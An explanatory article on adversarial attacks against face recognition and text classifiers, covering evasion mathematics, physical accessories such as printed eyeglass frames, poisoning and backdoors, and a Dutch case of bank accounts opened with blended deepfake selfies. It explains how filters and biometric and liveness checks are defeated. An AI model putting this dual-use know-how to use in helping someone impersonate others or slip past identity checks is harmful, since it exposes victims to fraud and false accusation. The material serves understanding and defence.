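# Adversarial attacks on facial recognition and text classifiers: what they achieve and who is harmed

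## How face recognition and text classifiers work, and how they are attacked

Face recognition systems compare pictures of faces to determine whether they show the same person. Text classifiers sort writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or abusive and acceptable comments. Both are built with machine learning, in which a training program adjusts a large set of numbers until the system gets most of a collection of examples right. Engineers don't write the rules for telling two faces apart or spotting an insult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* includes an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for instance to unlock a phone or a banking app.

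An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a face recognition system or text classifier fail. The attacker may alter the system's input, corrupt the examples it learns from, or use its outputs to extract private information. Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them but a person would still judge them correctly.

Research on adversarial attacks began with spam filters. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), two research groups showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past the simple filters of the time. Many researchers hoped that more complex models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to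 compute misleading inputs, and Szegedy's group used it on deep neural networks, which were then becoming dominant in image recognition. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single step in 2014, and by 2016 Sharif and colleagues had used printed eyeglass frames to carry out attacks in the physical world.

### From a face to a score

In a face recognition system, a detector first finds the face in a photograph. Software then locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position, and crops away the rest of the image. A neural network converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the face's position in an abstract space. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses 128 numbers per face, and *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses 512.

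No single number corresponds to anything a person could name, but training makes the numbers useful together. Schroff and colleagues showed their network three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until its numbers for the matching pair were closer together than those for the mismatched pair by a set margin. They used between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people. A network trained this way can also compare faces that were not in its training data, so a bank does not have to retrain its system for each new customer.

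To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, most systems compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use a distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length one, as in FaceNet and ArcFace, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, so the two measures rank pairs of faces in the same order. The system declares a match when the similarity reaches a preset match threshold.

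Suppose the match threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If an impostor's embedding is 70 degrees from the victim's, it scores 0.34 and the system rejects it. If the impostor alters the picture so that the angle falls to 58 degrees, the score rises to 0.53 and the system accepts it. These angles are illustrative but plausible. On a standard collection of news photographs, Deng and colleagues measured an average of 28 degrees between a picture and the centre of the same person's pictures, and 67 degrees between one person's centre and the nearest other person's. Attacks do produce shifts of roughly this size. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), adding a computed patch to the image raised the average similarity between attacker and target on a FaceNet model from 0.18 to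 0.48, which reduced the angle from roughly 80 degrees to 61, and 27% of the attempts crossed the match threshold.

The 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. In the same patch experiment, a second model gave randomly chosen strangers an average similarity of 0.68 before any attack, so a threshold of 0.5 would have let nearly everyone through. Engineers therefore score many pairs of different people and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of those pairs, called the false accept rate, exceeds it. When Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, did this for four common research models with a false accept rate of 1%, the thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. At 0.18, the impostor's original score of 0.34 would already have counted as a match.

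Stricter settings make attacks harder. For ArcFace, *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) lists a maximum distance of 0.76 when one false accept in 1,000 is tolerable, 0.69 for one in 10,000 and 0.62 for one in 100,000. Stricter settings also reject more honest users, because age and a turned head widen the angle between two pictures of the same person.

Two faces can also get a high similarity score without looking alike to a person. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that generates faces visibly unlike their targets. More than 92.8% of them passed a threshold meant for high-security uses, and some scored higher than genuine pairs of photographs. A guard comparing the two pictures would probably have objected, but many automated checks involve no human review.

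The consequences of a match depend on the task. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Identification searches for a face among many, such as a gallery of police photographs or of people barred from a casino. More comparisons produce more false matches. A false accept rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable at a gate, but a search through 100,000 strangers at that rate returns about 100 wrong matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also separates identification, where a threshold applies, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and an examiner receives a list of candidates however weak the resemblance.

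Errors in face recognition searches can do grave harm even without an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded face, and that he spent 17 months in jail. This kind of error, in which a system wrongly flags a harmless person or text, is called a false positive.

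An attacker may try to be recognised as a specific other person (impersonation) or to avoid being recognised as themselves (dodging). When the system searches a gallery, dodging succeeds only if the attacker's face scores below the match threshold against every picture of them in the gallery.

### From words to a score

The simplest text classifiers give each word a weight, learned from examples that people have labelled. Logistic regression, a standard method, adds the weights of the words in a message to a fixed starting value and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The classifier then compares the probability with a cut-off to make a decision.

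A spam filter might start each message's score at −1.0, add 2.2 if the message contains the word "prize", convert the total to a probability, and block the message if that probability exceeds 0.5 (all numbers are invented). A message with "prize" and no other weighted words scores 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77, so the filter blocks it. The sender then adds the word "meeting", which has a weight of −1.5 because it appeared mostly in office mail during training. The score falls to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, so the filter delivers the message with the advertisement otherwise unchanged. The attacks of 2004 exploited filters that add up word weights in this way.

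Most modern text classifiers take account of each word's context. They split the text into words and fragments of words, give each piece an embedding, and pass the embeddings through layers of a neural network that adjust each one according to the pieces around it. "Kill" therefore counts differently in "kill the process" and "kill yourself". A final layer produces a score for each category. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also classify text if asked to. Using context makes these classifiers much harder to fool with a stray word, but the decision still depends on a score and a cut-off, so an attacker only needs to move the text's score past the cut-off.

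### The evasion problem

An evasion attack alters an input to a finished system so that the system gives the wrong answer. In mathematical terms, let *x* be the original input, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The attacker looks for a change *d*, no larger than some limit ε, such that

f(x + d) ≠ y

if any wrong answer will do, or

f(x + d) = t

if the attacker wants a particular answer *t*. For faces the condition concerns the similarity score. Write *e* for the network that produces embeddings, τ for the match threshold, *v* for the victim's stored picture and *r* for a stored picture of the attacker. Impersonation then requires cos(e(x + d), e(v)) ≥ τ, and dodging requires cos(e(x + d), e(r)) < τ.

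An attack must keep *d* within a limit as well as produce a wrong answer, because otherwise an attacker could "fool" the system by submitting a photograph of somebody else. For digital pictures, researchers usually limit the largest change to any one pixel, or the sum of the squared changes, as a rough stand-in for what people would notice. A pair of patterned glasses changes thousands of pixels a great deal but may not look odd to anyone, so for attacks with physical objects, researchers restrict where the change may fall but not how strong it is.

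An attacker with access to the network can use gradients to search for *d* efficiently. A picture consists of numbers that can rise or fall by tiny amounts, and the gradient lists how the score would respond to a slight change in each one. The attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that helps the attack, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus but changes the network and holds the pictures fixed.

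The steps can stay small because there are so many pixels. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, a usual size for face recognition, contains 37,632 numbers. If their effects added up, each number would need to contribute only about five millionths on average to lift the score in the earlier example from 0.34 to 0.53. In real networks the effects don't just add up, and perturbations this finely tuned can be fragile. When Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the resampling grid for a set of altered photographs by half a pixel of the resized image, the success rate of a standard gradient attack against one of the models fell by 55.5 percentage points.

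Text does not allow such small changes. No word lies a thousandth of the way from "terrible" to "poor", and changing a letter produces either another word or a visible misspelling. The attacker has to search for substitutions by proposing replacements that a reader would accept, scoring the altered text, and keeping the replacements that move the score in the right direction. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible substitutes for each has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions, which is too many to try, so search programs usually go word by word, starting with the words that affect the score most. Vassilev and colleagues add that the altered text must keep its meaning. Getting an insult past a filter is useless to the attacker if readers no longer recognize it as an insult. Human readers have an advantage over filters here, because they can easily work out what a garbled word means.

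### Where in a system's life an attack falls

Evasion attacks happen while a system is in use, but face recognition can also be attacked earlier, at enrolment, when the system stores the reference picture it will compare with anyone who later claims that identity. A corrupted reference, such as a passport photograph blended from two people's faces, can let the wrong person through repeatedly with no further tampering.

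A poisoning attack corrupts the data a system is trained on, so that it later gives wrong answers. A spammer might do this to a filter that learns from incoming mail. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which its developer is likely to notice in routine accuracy tests. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain pair of sunglasses. A backdoor is harder to find because the model can perform normally on all other inputs. To use one, the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later present the trigger.

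Some attacks extract data from a trained model without changing its answers. The attacker queries the model and uses its outputs to reconstruct a face or text from the training data, to find out whether a particular person's record was in that data, or to copy the model itself. These attacks can expose people who have never used the system.

An attacker can feed false images to a face check in two ways while it is in use. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video playing on a phone. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, point out that human observers tend to notice such props, particularly in staffed places like airports. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's feed with a false picture or video. Remote services try to stop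 both with a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera now. A liveness check that only looks for signs of paper or a screen may do little against injection, because an injected video doesn't have to be filmed from either.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including the learned parameters used to compute gradients. Outsiders seldom have this knowledge of a commercial system, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how badly a system could fail. A black-box attack doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker can submit inputs and observe the outputs, and learns more from a similarity score than from just "match" or "no match".

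The attacker's main constraint is then the number of attempts. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. Face recognition at strict settings can require far more. *Breaking High Confidence* compares three attacks designed to use between 4,000 and 300,000 queries and finds that they succeed only about 1% of the time when limited to 100 queries. A service that locks an account after a few failed attempts and does not reveal its scores denies attackers much of what these methods depend on.

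Attacks built on one model tend to work on others, a property called transfer. An attacker can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model, with full access to its gradients, and submit only the finished result to the real system. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. Even an attack that succeeds against several public models may fail against the one a particular bank uses.

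A skilled attacker could use optimisation to evade a classifier, but many attackers outside the laboratory use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a trusted one to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. These attempts used masks, deepfakes (synthetic pictures or videos of a person) and other people's photographs.

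### Four questions for every case

Asking who gains, who is deceived, who loses, and who could have prevented the harm does more to distinguish cases than comparing success rates, which do not show who was harmed.

An attack often harms someone other than the operator of the system it deceives. If a fraudster uses an altered selfie to open a bank account in someone else's name, debt collectors may pursue the person named on the account. When an abusive message gets past a platform's filter, the recipient reads it. The attacker is not always the wrongdoer, either. People who alter their own photographs so that a company cannot add them to a face database are also carrying out an evasion attack, and the only party that might lose is a company that never asked for their consent.

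The developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people, usually share the work of preventing attacks. The developer can test the model against known attacks and publish the results. The deployer can set the threshold, limit repeated attempts, and decide whether a person reviews doubtful cases before anyone loses money, a job or their liberty.

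## Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition in the laboratory

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) is a frequent reference point in research on physical attacks against face recognition. The researchers printed colourful patterns on photo paper, cut them to the shape of thick eyeglass frames and stuck them to a real pair of glasses. Printing one pair cost about 22 cents. Three of the four authors wore the glasses in front of a camera, and the face recognition networks usually failed to recognise them. In some cases a network misidentified the wearer as a particular film star.

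The group wanted an attack that used a physical object, because someone walking past a camera cannot edit the picture. The object also had to look innocent to bystanders, so that a wearer who was questioned could plausibly blame the software. The networks the group fooled are now a decade old, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but most later physical attacks borrowed parts of the method.

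### From pixels to printed frames

The researchers first let the attack change any pixel of a face in a digital photograph. It succeeded every time, changing each pixel by an average of only 1.7 units, probably too little for a person to notice. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units per pixel, about 13 times the attack's average change.

They therefore confined the change to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there vary freely. A program started from frames in a single colour and used gradients to adjust the colours step by step. For impersonation, it looked for the pattern *r* that made this total as small as possible:

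Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over several photographs *x* of the wearer because a pattern fitted to just one can fail when the wearer's pose or expression changes. L is a penalty that shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the target *t*. For dodging, the program instead lowered the probability of the wearer's real identity.

The other two terms keep the pattern usable outside the computer. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

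TV(r) = Σ √((r[i,j] − r[i+1,j])² + (r[i,j] − r[i,j+1])²)

Scattered dots score high on this measure, and gradual patches of colour score low. Cameras do not reliably capture extreme jumps between adjacent pixels, so an attack that depends on them may fail in a photograph. Smooth patches also look more like a design someone might choose.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a screen can show but a printer cannot produce. For each pixel, the program multiplies the distances between its colour and each colour in a printable set. The product is near zero if the pixel closely matches any one of them and large if it is far from all of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much on-screen effectiveness the attacker trades for a pattern that survives printing.

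### Three wearers and their targets

This was a white-box attack on three networks, since the researchers had the networks' parameters. The first network could recognise 2,622 celebrities, and the researchers attacked it only with digital pictures. They adapted it into two smaller networks that could also recognise the researchers themselves, one covering ten people and the other 143.

These networks assigned a probability to every person on a fixed list and returned the most probable name, whereas most face recognition systems compare a face's embedding with that of a stored picture. An impostor could therefore pass as someone on the list even if the network assigned that person only a modest probability, as long as everyone else's was lower.

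In the physical tests, the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Dodging worked in at least 97% of the photographs for five of the six combinations of wearer and network. In the sixth, the wearer was the only person with glasses in the smaller network's training pictures. His first frames never fooled that network, perhaps because it had learned to associate glasses with him. A larger and more conspicuous pair raised the rate to 80%.

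Impersonation results varied much more. Sharif and colleagues chose the targets at random and counted a photograph as a success if the network gave the target the highest probability. They then recounted, also requiring that probability to reach a minimum set so that the network would rarely or never accept an ordinary stranger.

| Wearer | Target | People the network could name | Success | Success with a minimum probability |
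|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 88% | 48% |
| Woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 10 | 88% | 75% |
| Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 10 | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

At a success rate of 16% per photograph, an impostor would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five tries, if the attempts were independent. When the system applied the minimum probability, the same two impersonations never worked. Success also depended heavily on the target, and a thief who wants to unlock a particular person's phone can't choose an easier target.

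### Moving heads and changing light

Sharif and colleagues (2019) tested their frames again under harder conditions in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. Three wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle while a camera filmed them, and four networks classified the video. The 2016 method succeeded in an average of 67% of the images for dodging and 31% for impersonation, but the results varied widely. One wearer's dodging frames had a 0% success rate against three of the four networks, and six of the twelve impersonation attempts also had a 0% success rate.

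A newer method trained a separate network to draw eyeglass patterns and raised the averages to 97% and 70%. But the researchers picked a new random target whenever an impersonation failed, and sometimes went through four people before one worked. When they counted only matches above a sensible confidence threshold, the success rate for four of the twelve impersonations fell to 0%.

The patterns had to account for lighting. The group varied the light from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, and patterns computed for this range still prevented recognition in 96% of the images. When they left lighting out of the calculation for one wearer, his average success rate fell from 88% to 40%, though with so few tests the difference was only marginally significant. Against one of the two types of network, turning the head ten degrees away from the camera also roughly halved the odds of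 success.

Komkov and Petiushko (2019) replaced the glasses with a printed rectangular sticker on the front of a hat in *AdvHat*, and aimed only to avoid recognition. They tested ten people aged 5 to 36 against a public ArcFace model whose parameters they had. In most cases, the sticker lowered the similarity between the wearer and their stored picture by more than 0.5, compared with a photograph in the same hat without it. Only one person still scored above 0.2 with the sticker. The patterns looked rather like raised eyebrows, which Komkov and Petiushko connect with evidence that people rely heavily on eyebrows to recognise faces.

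The sticker worked best when the hat came down to the eyes. Four of the ten people repeated the test with tilted or turned heads and in different light, and the sticker still worked, though less well as the head leaned back. Komkov and Petiushko call the test set "crucially small".

### Models the attacker has never seen

Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually has to rely on repeated queries or on transfer, where images that fool one network also fool another. With the 2019 eyeglasses, 20% to 28% of the images that fooled one type of network also fooled a second type, while 44% to 52% of those that fooled the second type also fooled the first.

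Attacks that queried the target system worked better, at least with digital images. In 2016 the group had attacked Face++, a commercial face recognition service, by submitting altered pictures and using the results to refine them. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. However, the glasses were only added digitally, and the researchers had set up the service to recognise just ten people.

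In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tested whether makeup designed to fool one face recognition model would also fool another. They used a FaceNet model to compute where ordinary-looking makeup would disturb recognition most, and a makeup artist applied it to 20 people. Each person then walked down a corridor past two cameras connected to a different model, ArcFace. It recognised them in 1.22% of the video frames, compared with 33.73% when they wore random makeup of similar strength and 47.57% when they wore none. The random makeup results show that cosmetics alone explain only part of the drop. However, the corridor was already difficult for the model, which missed bare faces more than half the time, and all the participants were between 20 and 28.

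Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, came closer to testing products in use. They 3D-printed coloured pieces that cover part of the face, such as the area around the eyes and nose, and pasted them onto volunteers. Unlike a printed sheet, which looks flat to a depth sensor, these pieces have the relief of a real face. The researchers computed the pieces by starting from the victim's own features and staying within the range of real human faces, which helped the attack transfer to unknown models.

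The team enrolled the victims on two phones and two access control systems, then had attackers try to pass as the victims. The attack worked for 23 of 50 attacker-victim pairs on one device, and for six, seven and three of ten pairs on the others. These are high rates for commercial devices with several sensors. But the researchers chose the devices and ran the tests themselves, and they withheld the manufacturers' names, so outsiders cannot check the result on the same products. The printed piece also has features of the victim's face, so it is close to a partial mask and only loosely fits the definition of an adversarial example.

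Older accessories look weaker in more recent comparisons. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* lists an impersonation rate of 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for the hat sticker, compared with 27% for its own digital patch. The comparison comes from the patch's developers, and Komkov and Petiushko did not design their sticker for impersonation.

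### Face paint and reflections in 2026

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect people from automated surveillance, for instance at lawful protests. The Luxembourg Army funded the research, and the paper also mentions military uses. The researchers looked for painted stripes and chevrons that would disrupt many face recognition models on any face, so that users would not need a personal pattern. A helper could apply the paint in five to ten minutes.

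The group photographed 20 volunteers in five poses and at two distances, with and without paint, and ran the 1,120 photographs through ten models. Without paint, the models correctly matched an average of 99.5% of the pairs of pictures showing the same person. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the best optimised pattern to 80.2%. In computer-generated pictures of painted faces, the same optimised pattern had lowered accuracy to 26.2%, so most of the predicted effect did not appear on real skin. Part of the gap probably comes from the photographs, whose even light and high quality made the volunteers easy to recognise.

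Results also depended on the model. One FaceNet model was right only 48.7% of the time against the most effective pattern, while all three models built on transformers, a newer network design, stayed above 90%. Someone who wears the paint in the street cannot know which kind of model the camera system uses.

Several volunteers reported that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use strict match thresholds, which would make dodging easier. They expect the paint to work better in searches of very large galleries. But in an investigative search without a match threshold, a painted person may still appear near the top of the examiner's list despite a lower score.

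Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion from the nineteenth century. A sheet of glass between the attacker and the camera reflects a picture of the target's face, so that the camera records a mixture:

captured image = (1 − R) · attacker + R · target

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in the experiment. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and computes nothing. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested the illusion with pictures of 100 people on five face recognition models, three presentation attack detectors and four morph detectors, which look for signs that a photograph blends two faces.

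The highest reported figure is for ArcFace, which accepted 32.75% of the video frames as somebody other than the attacker. Most of these matched a third person who had no part in the attack (25.34% of all frames) rather than the projected target (6.73%). Across the five models, between 0.47% and 9.30% of frames matched the target. These figures assume a lenient false accept rate of 5%, so some of the third-person matches might have occurred without any reflection. At a stricter 1%, ArcFace matched no frames to the target, and the most vulnerable model matched 7.26%.

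However, an attacker may need only one successful video frame. The most vulnerable model accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos, even at the stricter setting. Some video frames also had weak reflections, so the averages understate what the strongest version of the attack can do.

The larger problem is that the experiment involved no living people. Every "attacker" was a photograph on a laptop screen, and the researchers strengthened the ghost by dimming the laptop, which nobody can do with a real face. This makes the results for the presentation-attack detectors especially hard to interpret. Such detectors are meant to catch photographs shown on a screen, yet they accepted about 90% to 95% of them as live even without the ghost. They accepted between 79.5% and 94.5% of the frames with the ghost at full strength, and for two of the three detectors, adding the ghost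 made acceptance less likely.

The morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the ghost frames at a setting that wrongly flags 3% of genuine pictures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained these detectors themselves because they could not obtain the public benchmarks and models they had requested, so the range may not apply to the detectors that passport authorities use. The experiment never showed the presentation-attack detectors a live face, so the researchers' argument that living subjects would not have changed their conclusions is doubtful for those detectors.

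### What a guard would notice

Many of these attacks would fail if somebody looked closely. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposes a cap with small infrared lights on its peak, states that a wanted person can escape this way if the police rely on software and do not go through the recordings themselves. Guetta and colleagues point out that staff often ask people to take off hats and glasses during identification, which would stop an attack that uses printed frames or a hat sticker. A guard would almost certainly notice a painted face or a sheet of glass in front of the camera, but would find it harder to object to subtle makeup.

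*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* reports a test of how natural the eyeglass patterns looked. In it, 301 people looked at pictures of eyeglasses and judged whether each design was real or generated by an algorithm. They marked 61% of the ordinary designs as real, 45% of the patterns the newer method produced for physical use, and 34% of those from the 2016 method. However, the participants saw only flat pictures, and nobody had asked them to watch for an impostor. A guard who sees the glasses on a face might be more suspicious, or might pay them little attention.

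A more natural look can also weaken the attack. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* includes a test on software that follows pedestrians from one camera to another. On a model the attack had not used, an undisguised patch cut a standard measure of retrieval accuracy from 72% to 0.4%, while a natural-looking patch cut it only to 43%.

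### Who an impersonation would harm

If someone used printed glasses to get past a lock, the person impersonated could suffer the most. An impostor who unlocked the victim's phone might read their messages or spend their money. At an office door, the log would show that the victim had entered, and the victim would have to explain why it was wrong. This would be harder because the attack need not leave any sign of tampering, a deniability that Sharif and colleagues describe as an advantage for the wearer. In a police search, a false match could make the victim a suspect, and false matches have led to wrongful arrests even without an attacker.

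Dodging can also harm a bystander. A system that always returns the most probable name will attribute the wearer's actions to someone else, whom the wearer did not choose. Sharif and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that people who only want privacy might prefer to stop the software from detecting a face at all. They did this in digital pictures for all 20 faces they tried, by adding accessories such as wigs and hats and altering some pixels. A match threshold also reduces the risk to bystanders because it lets the system return no name.

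These experiments show only possible harm. The people impersonated were colleagues, volunteers and celebrities from research collections, and the experiments gave nobody access to their real accounts. Sharif and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe what an impostor could do, but they cite no crime involving an optimised accessory. The attempts at benefit fraud that ID.me recorded used simpler methods.

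Staff at a door or kiosk can stop many attacks that rely on something worn, but remote checks lack this protection. A person who applies for a bank account from home supplies the picture, and can alter the selfie without printing or wearing anything.

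## Bank accounts opened with altered selfies

In 2025 an Amsterdam man opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks. The bank let customers apply from a phone by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie, and software checked that the two faces matched. He got past the software with doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*. *Deepfake and fraud*, by the Dutch insurers' association Verbond van Verzekeraars, explains that he used generative AI to combine his own passport photograph with other people's.

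Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people looking for a home. An advertisement on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, offered a flat in Amsterdam for rent, and the advertiser asked anyone who enquired for a copy of their identity document. House hunters are used to such requests and have little reason to refuse when many people want the same flat.

ABN AMRO investigated after one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, and it uncovered what prosecutors called "extensive fraud". Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* adds that the software had accepted this pair and a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. Brightside sells security training and relied on press reports, so this detail is less certain than what was revealed in court.

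At a hearing in March 2026 the man denied knowing about any deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself on his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that somebody else had taken over the computer remotely and generated the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. When the court asked how the original photographs had reached his phone, he replied, "Maybe via links on Telegram".

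The court had planned to rule on 31 March but ruled on 17 June. It sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to an NOS report carried by Drimble, *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto's vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). By then the number of accounts had risen from 46 to 47. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). In March, prosecutors had asked for less than half that amount.

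He may not have worked alone. On 28 October 2026, police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere, near Amsterdam, on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents, obtaining personal data unlawfully and laundering money. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* does not name the bank, but mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. If the cases are connected, the bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document. No court has yet ruled on the allegations against the second man.

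### Likeness without presence

The bank's software scored how alike two pictures were. This score does not indicate where either picture came from. A man's live selfie and a retouched photograph of him can produce almost the same embedding.

A blend doesn't have to resemble the victim closely either. The embeddings of two strangers usually lie nearly at right angles. With a match threshold of 0.5, the illustrative value from the first section, the selfie's embedding must be within 60 degrees of the document photograph's, so an impostor who starts 90 degrees away has to move his embedding a third of the way. The resulting face could still look far more like him than like the victim, which may explain how a man's face could match a woman's document. This is a simplification, because the embedding doesn't move in exact proportion to the mix of the two photographs, and real thresholds differ.

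Raising the match threshold to 0.71, which corresponds to 45 degrees, would require the impostor in this example to cover half the distance instead of a third. But honest customers would also begin to fail the match, because an adult's Dutch passport is valid for ten years and its photograph may be even older.

It is also unclear which pictures the man altered. DutchNews.nl describes doctored selfies, but the charges included forging documents. If he also changed the photograph on a document, the software was comparing two pictures he had altered, and even a perfect match would not have shown that he was the person named on the document.

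### A forgery or an adversarial example?

The selfie that gave him away fits the definition of an adversarial example, provided Brightside is right that the software accepted it. He altered the input on purpose, the model made an error, and a person who looked at the image saw a man where there should have been a woman. The other selfies are harder to classify. A good blend of two men of similar age might get past a bank clerk as easily as it gets past software, which would make it an ordinary forgery.

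The method also differs from the attacks with eyeglass frames and hats, which used gradients or many queries to find a pattern that moved the score. To blend faces, an attacker needs only free or cheap software and the knowledge that the check is based on resemblance. In both kinds of attack, the attacker tries to make an image similar enough to the victim's picture to reach the match threshold. The bank gets the same wrong answer either way, so what the attack is called matters little for deciding who is responsible.

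The difference between a gradient attack and a blended selfie matters when choosing a defence. Slight resampling can disrupt the finely tuned pixel values of a gradient attack, but it would probably do little to a blended selfie, which resembles the victim in the shape of the face. Training a network to resist small pixel changes wouldn't help either. The network correctly detects some of the victim's features in the picture, but it wasn't designed to check whether the picture shows a real face.

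### What liveness checks add

Liveness checks are meant to supply this missing test. Passive checks analyse the picture for signs of a copy, such as the grain of paper, the pixel grid of a screen, or a face without depth. Active checks set the user a task, such as turning the head or following a dot. An active check may also flash a sequence of colours on the phone's screen and look for the same sequence reflected on the skin.

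A liveness check protects the face match only if both examine the same frames. In a badly designed app, an impostor could show his own living face to the liveness check and then submit an altered still for comparison. The app should accept a selfie *x* only if it is similar enough to the document photograph *v* and also passes the liveness check:

cos(e(x), e(v)) ≥ τ and L(x) ≥ λ

L is the liveness score and λ is its cut-off. The impostor's real face passes the liveness check but fails the first condition. A blended still image meets the first condition and, if the liveness check works, is rejected there.

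Software that alters a face while the camera is running can satisfy both. The impostor blinks and turns as instructed while the software redraws his features in every frame, so the video shows a living person's movements with someone else's face. Delivering the video requires an injection attack, which no longer takes much skill. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* reports that criminals can buy everything they need to defeat a bank's identity check for less than $300, and that fraudsters are already feeding deepfake videos into live checks.

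Injection-attack detection therefore checks how the picture arrived. The app can test whether the phone's operating system has been tampered with and whether the frames come from a physical camera. It can also compare the phone's motion sensors with the movement in the video, because a hand-held phone shakes slightly and the background should shake with it. But the phone belongs to the applicant, so a fraudster can try to falsify the data it sends, and the bank has no other device there to check that data against.

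Other detectors look for traces that generating software leaves in a picture. They learn from fakes made with known tools and may miss fakes made with new ones. Presentation-attack detection is also unreliable in some settings, as Fitzsimmons and Czajka's experiment showed with laptop photographs.

Whether any of this would have stopped the Amsterdam man depends on how he submitted his selfies, and Brightside notes that public reports do not establish whether he uploaded or injected them. If the app accepted pictures from the phone's storage, requiring a live capture might have stopped a man with ordinary photo-editing software. If he injected video, the bank would have needed injection detection, which is newer and less settled. Brightside adds that the 2025 revision of the US federal identity guidelines made detecting injection attacks an objective for checks at higher assurance levels.

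### Shanghai and Hong Kong

In April 2024 a member of the Dutch parliament asked the finance minister about a news report that hackers had copied people's faces and emptied their bank accounts. The minister answered in May that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024). This was accurate, but fraudsters elsewhere had been getting past face checks for years.

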